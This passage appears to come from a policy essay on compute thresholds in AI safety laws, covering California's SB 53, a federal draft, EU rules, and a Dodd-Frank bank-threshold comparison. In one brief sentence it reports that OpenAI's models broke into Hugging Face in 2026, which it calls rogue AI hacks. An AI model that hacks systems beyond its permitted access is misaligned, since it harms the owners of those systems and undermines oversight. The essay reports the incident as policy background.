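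Anthropic had a reason to want a rigid law. In June the administration had used export controls to take the company's models off the market, and a company in that position will want a judge to decide rather than an official with wide discretion. Hashim reads the draft as self-protection, which seems right, but the worry about favouritism is legitimate. A law can guard against it by requiring written findings and hearings, as the July text of FRONTIER does, without making its rules hard to change.

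### Evidence that rules change easily

Much recent history counts against the idea that these rules become hard to change. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Anthropic went through at least seven versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years. New York rewrote its law before it took effect.

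California offers the best evidence against Hashim's fear. SB 53 was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, but it did not stop stronger proposals. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

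The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, call for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, and the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. So a weak law may well lead to a stronger one, if legislators keep the power to pass it. For anyone who fears entrenchment, the most dangerous part of Anthropic's draft is its override of state law, which would have taken that power away from the states.

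The rules that changed quickly were also ones that their makers could change alone. Presidents and agencies can undo their own rules, and companies can rewrite their own policies. The AI Diffusion rule had also existed for only four months, so little had come to depend on it. Statutes that have been in use for years are harder to change. In Europe, new rules on genetically modified crops will apply ten years after the court ruling that exposed the problem with the existing law. No AI law is old enough to test this pattern properly.

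Officials quickly repealed two federal rules that used 10^26, and New York quickly rewrote a third text, yet the figure is now in more laws than before. None of the three California recommendations that the governor's office listed concerns the compute threshold, although standards for "all AI companies" could make it matter less.

### A bank threshold that moved

American bank supervision shows how slowly a threshold can change. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Many people soon thought the figure too low. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on supervision, suggested $100 billion, and Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also favoured a higher figure. Congress did not raise it until 2018, when it set the threshold at $250 billion.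 The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but because the lighter rules included long transition periods, it would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. In its own review, published the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also found that the looser rules and a softer attitude among supervisors had contributed. It estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022.

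The older threshold might not have saved the bank. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, far faster than the liquidity rules assumed. In July 2023, regulators proposed stricter capital requirements for banks above $100 billion, but had not adopted them when the administration changed in 2025. Congress has not restored the older threshold.

The case suggests that a statutory threshold can stay put for years after its own supporters doubt it, then change sharply, and that the change tends to be upward. The banks just above $50 billion paid for the rule every year and lobbied against it, while the people who benefited barely noticed it. An AI threshold is under the same pressure to rise, but if the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling, safety requires lowering the threshold. The one-way power in the July text of FRONTIER would write this upward bias into law. The comparison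 has limits, because a bank's assets do measure how much its failure could cost others, and one very large AI company is asking for a lower threshold.

### Remedies

Officials have to reconsider a threshold on its review date, but they don't have to change it. California's review would be more effective if the department's recommendation took effect unless the Legislature voted it down. The European procedure already works that way, but the Commission has to act first, and it hasn't. An expiry date would remove the need for someone to act first by ending the threshold unless legislators renewed it, but a deadlocked legislature would then let a safety rule lapse. It would be safer to replace an expired threshold with a stricter default.

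Some rules adjust without being amended. The AI Diffusion rule exempted any unpublished model weaker than the best model with public weights, so its coverage would have changed as public models improved. This made sense for export controls, because there is little point in restricting what anyone can download. The same design would be perverse in a safety rule, because publishing a dangerous model would exempt others from scrutiny.

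A law with several triggers depends less on any one number, as long as meeting one trigger is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute test and a spending test each miss 30% of dangerous models, and that their mistakes are independent. A law that covers models meeting either test misses 9% of the dangerous ones, while a law that requires both misses 51%. The state laws require both compute and revenue for their heaviest duties, so they miss more dangerous models than they would if either were enough. Legislators can also drop an outdated trigger and rely on the others, which should make the law easier to change.

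The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, goes furthest in this direction. It lists six measures of size, including company value, money raised, research spending, staff numbers and training compute, as well as a capability requirement. It sets the compute figure at 10^26 but lets a commission adjust it. Such a list brings more firms that are harmless under the law and adds definitions that must be maintained.

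The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would directly address small but dangerous models. It would also make the law depend on tests that become outdated within months, and on an agency that may lack the staff to replace them.

The European Commission can designate models individually, which lets it cover cases that general triggers miss. In the United States, Dodd-Frank gave a council of regulators a similar power to designate large financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated four, including the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and by October 2018 the council had released the others. The Federal Reserve also had discretion over banks the size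 of Silicon Valley Bank, but largely didn't use it. A designation power helps if the regulator has good information about models below the threshold and is willing to defend each decision in court. Otherwise it may do harm by letting legislators believe that the gaps are covered.

A mistaken threshold also does less harm when the duties attached to it are light. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bommasani and colleagues agree that transparency comes early, but they warn that first choices can shape policy for a long time, citing the early internet. Publishing a framework costs a company little, so it has little reason to fight over who must do so. Problems start when legislators attach heavier duties to a definition they chose for light ones, as is now happening in Illinois,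 where annual audits will begin in 2028.

### Signs of entrenchment

Nobody can observe entrenchment directly, but several things would show it, and some have already happened.

1. **The number stays while the reason for it changes.** The figure of 10^26 first marked models larger than any in existence and now defines the frontier. If legislators next defend it as a way to spare small firms, it will have had a third justification.

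2. **Laws cite each other.** California's duty to align with federal definitions is an early case. The sign would be stronger if a review kept 10^26 mainly because New York and Illinois use it.

3. **A review recommends a change and nothing follows.** The first chance to see this comes in 2027, when California's legislators should have the department's recommendations while they debate the new safety bills. If they add powers to SB 53 and leave a definition that the department has criticised, convenience will no longer explain it.

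4. **Former opponents defend the rule.** The department may publish every comment it received, with the sender's name. Researchers could compare them with what the same companies told legislators about SB 1047 in 2024. A company that disliked the threshold then and wants to keep it now, because its compliance programme depends on it, would be good evidence for Pierson's explanation. Auditors who ask for wider coverage every year would fit Voß and Simons better.

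5. **Officials use exemptions and guidance to avoid changing the number.** The Commission could do this by accepting many arguments that models above 10^25 lack the relevant capabilities. Each decision might be right, and together they would show that the threshold no longer does its job.
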